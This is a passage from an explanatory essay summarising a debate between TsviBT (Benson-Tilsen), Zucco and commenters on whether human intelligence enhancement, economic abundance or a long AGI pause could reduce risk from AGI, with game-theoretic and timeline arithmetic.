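Finding a method that works in adults is difficult. TsviBT considers several approaches plausible but speculative, hard to speed up and in some cases dangerous. Geneticists can compare millions of living people to see how genes relate to intelligence, but nobody has comparable evidence about a drug that rewires an adult brain. Researchers could try such a drug on chimpanzees, but if a chimpanzee got better at fishing for termites, they would learn little about the drug's effect on human creativity. Adult methods deserve research because of the time they would save, but no plan for the next decade should depend on them.

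### Would human abundance make AGI unnecessary?

Supporters of AGI say it would cure diseases, extend life and provide cheap energy. TsviBT argues that if millions of human geniuses were already doing this, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI and less public support for it. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research.

One commenter replied that people build AGI because they think they can, not because they expect a shortage of clever humans. They also expect AGI to be cheaper than human geniuses, easier to control and available much sooner. Zucco doubted that society would give up AGI if it could build AGI first. A company that stopped would still have to worry about competitors that didn't.

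Benson-Tilsen accepts that abundance might not stop an isolated company, which can always say that someone else will build AGI anyway. He thinks the argument matters more for a global ban, because opponents would object that the ban was delaying a cure for cancer. The fishing game illustrates his point. If each country's yearly profit from keeping to the quota rose from 3 to 4, cooperation would pay as long as the chance of the game continuing was at least 0.25, instead of 0.5. Similarly, a country already prospering without AGI would gain less by breaking a ban.

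Abundance from enhanced people helps much less if governments expect the first country to build AGI to gain a permanent advantage. It would also take decades to arrive, and AI might provide much of it first. Abundance is therefore a better explanation of how a ban could last than of how governments could agree to one.

### Short, long and lengthened timelines

If AGI is likely within about 15 years and nobody stops it, enhanced children will be too late to help. The useful enhancements will be AI tools for defenders and safety researchers. Governments should use any head start mainly to get repairs made, and should also give defenders abroad access to these tools before open models catch up. Bostrom (2026) often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A brief pause would give safety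 researchers more time but would be too short for enhanced children to grow up.

If AGI is 30 years away or more, it makes sense to fund human enhancement now, because the time children take to grow up can't be shortened later. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) recommends working on plans for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten. Zucco would treat enhancement as a secondary investment to hedge against uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen thinks the next dollar would do much more good if spent on enhancement or a global ban than on alignment research, partly because he believes more money barely helps alignment. The recent success of automated alignment research on measurable problems weakens that belief, so Zucco's position is easier to defend.

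The case for enhancing people first is strongest if AGI is deliberately delayed. A pause that cut the yearly chance of AGI from 5 to 1 percent would raise the plan's chance of finishing in time from about 10 to 64 percent. But the pause would have to last at least 25 to 35 years, and governments would have to restrain research on algorithms as well as limit large data centres. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given model each year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^18 after 25 years, which one of today's AI chips could do in a few hours. If the pause collapsed after 15 years, AGI might be far easier to build, and the enhanced children would still be at school.
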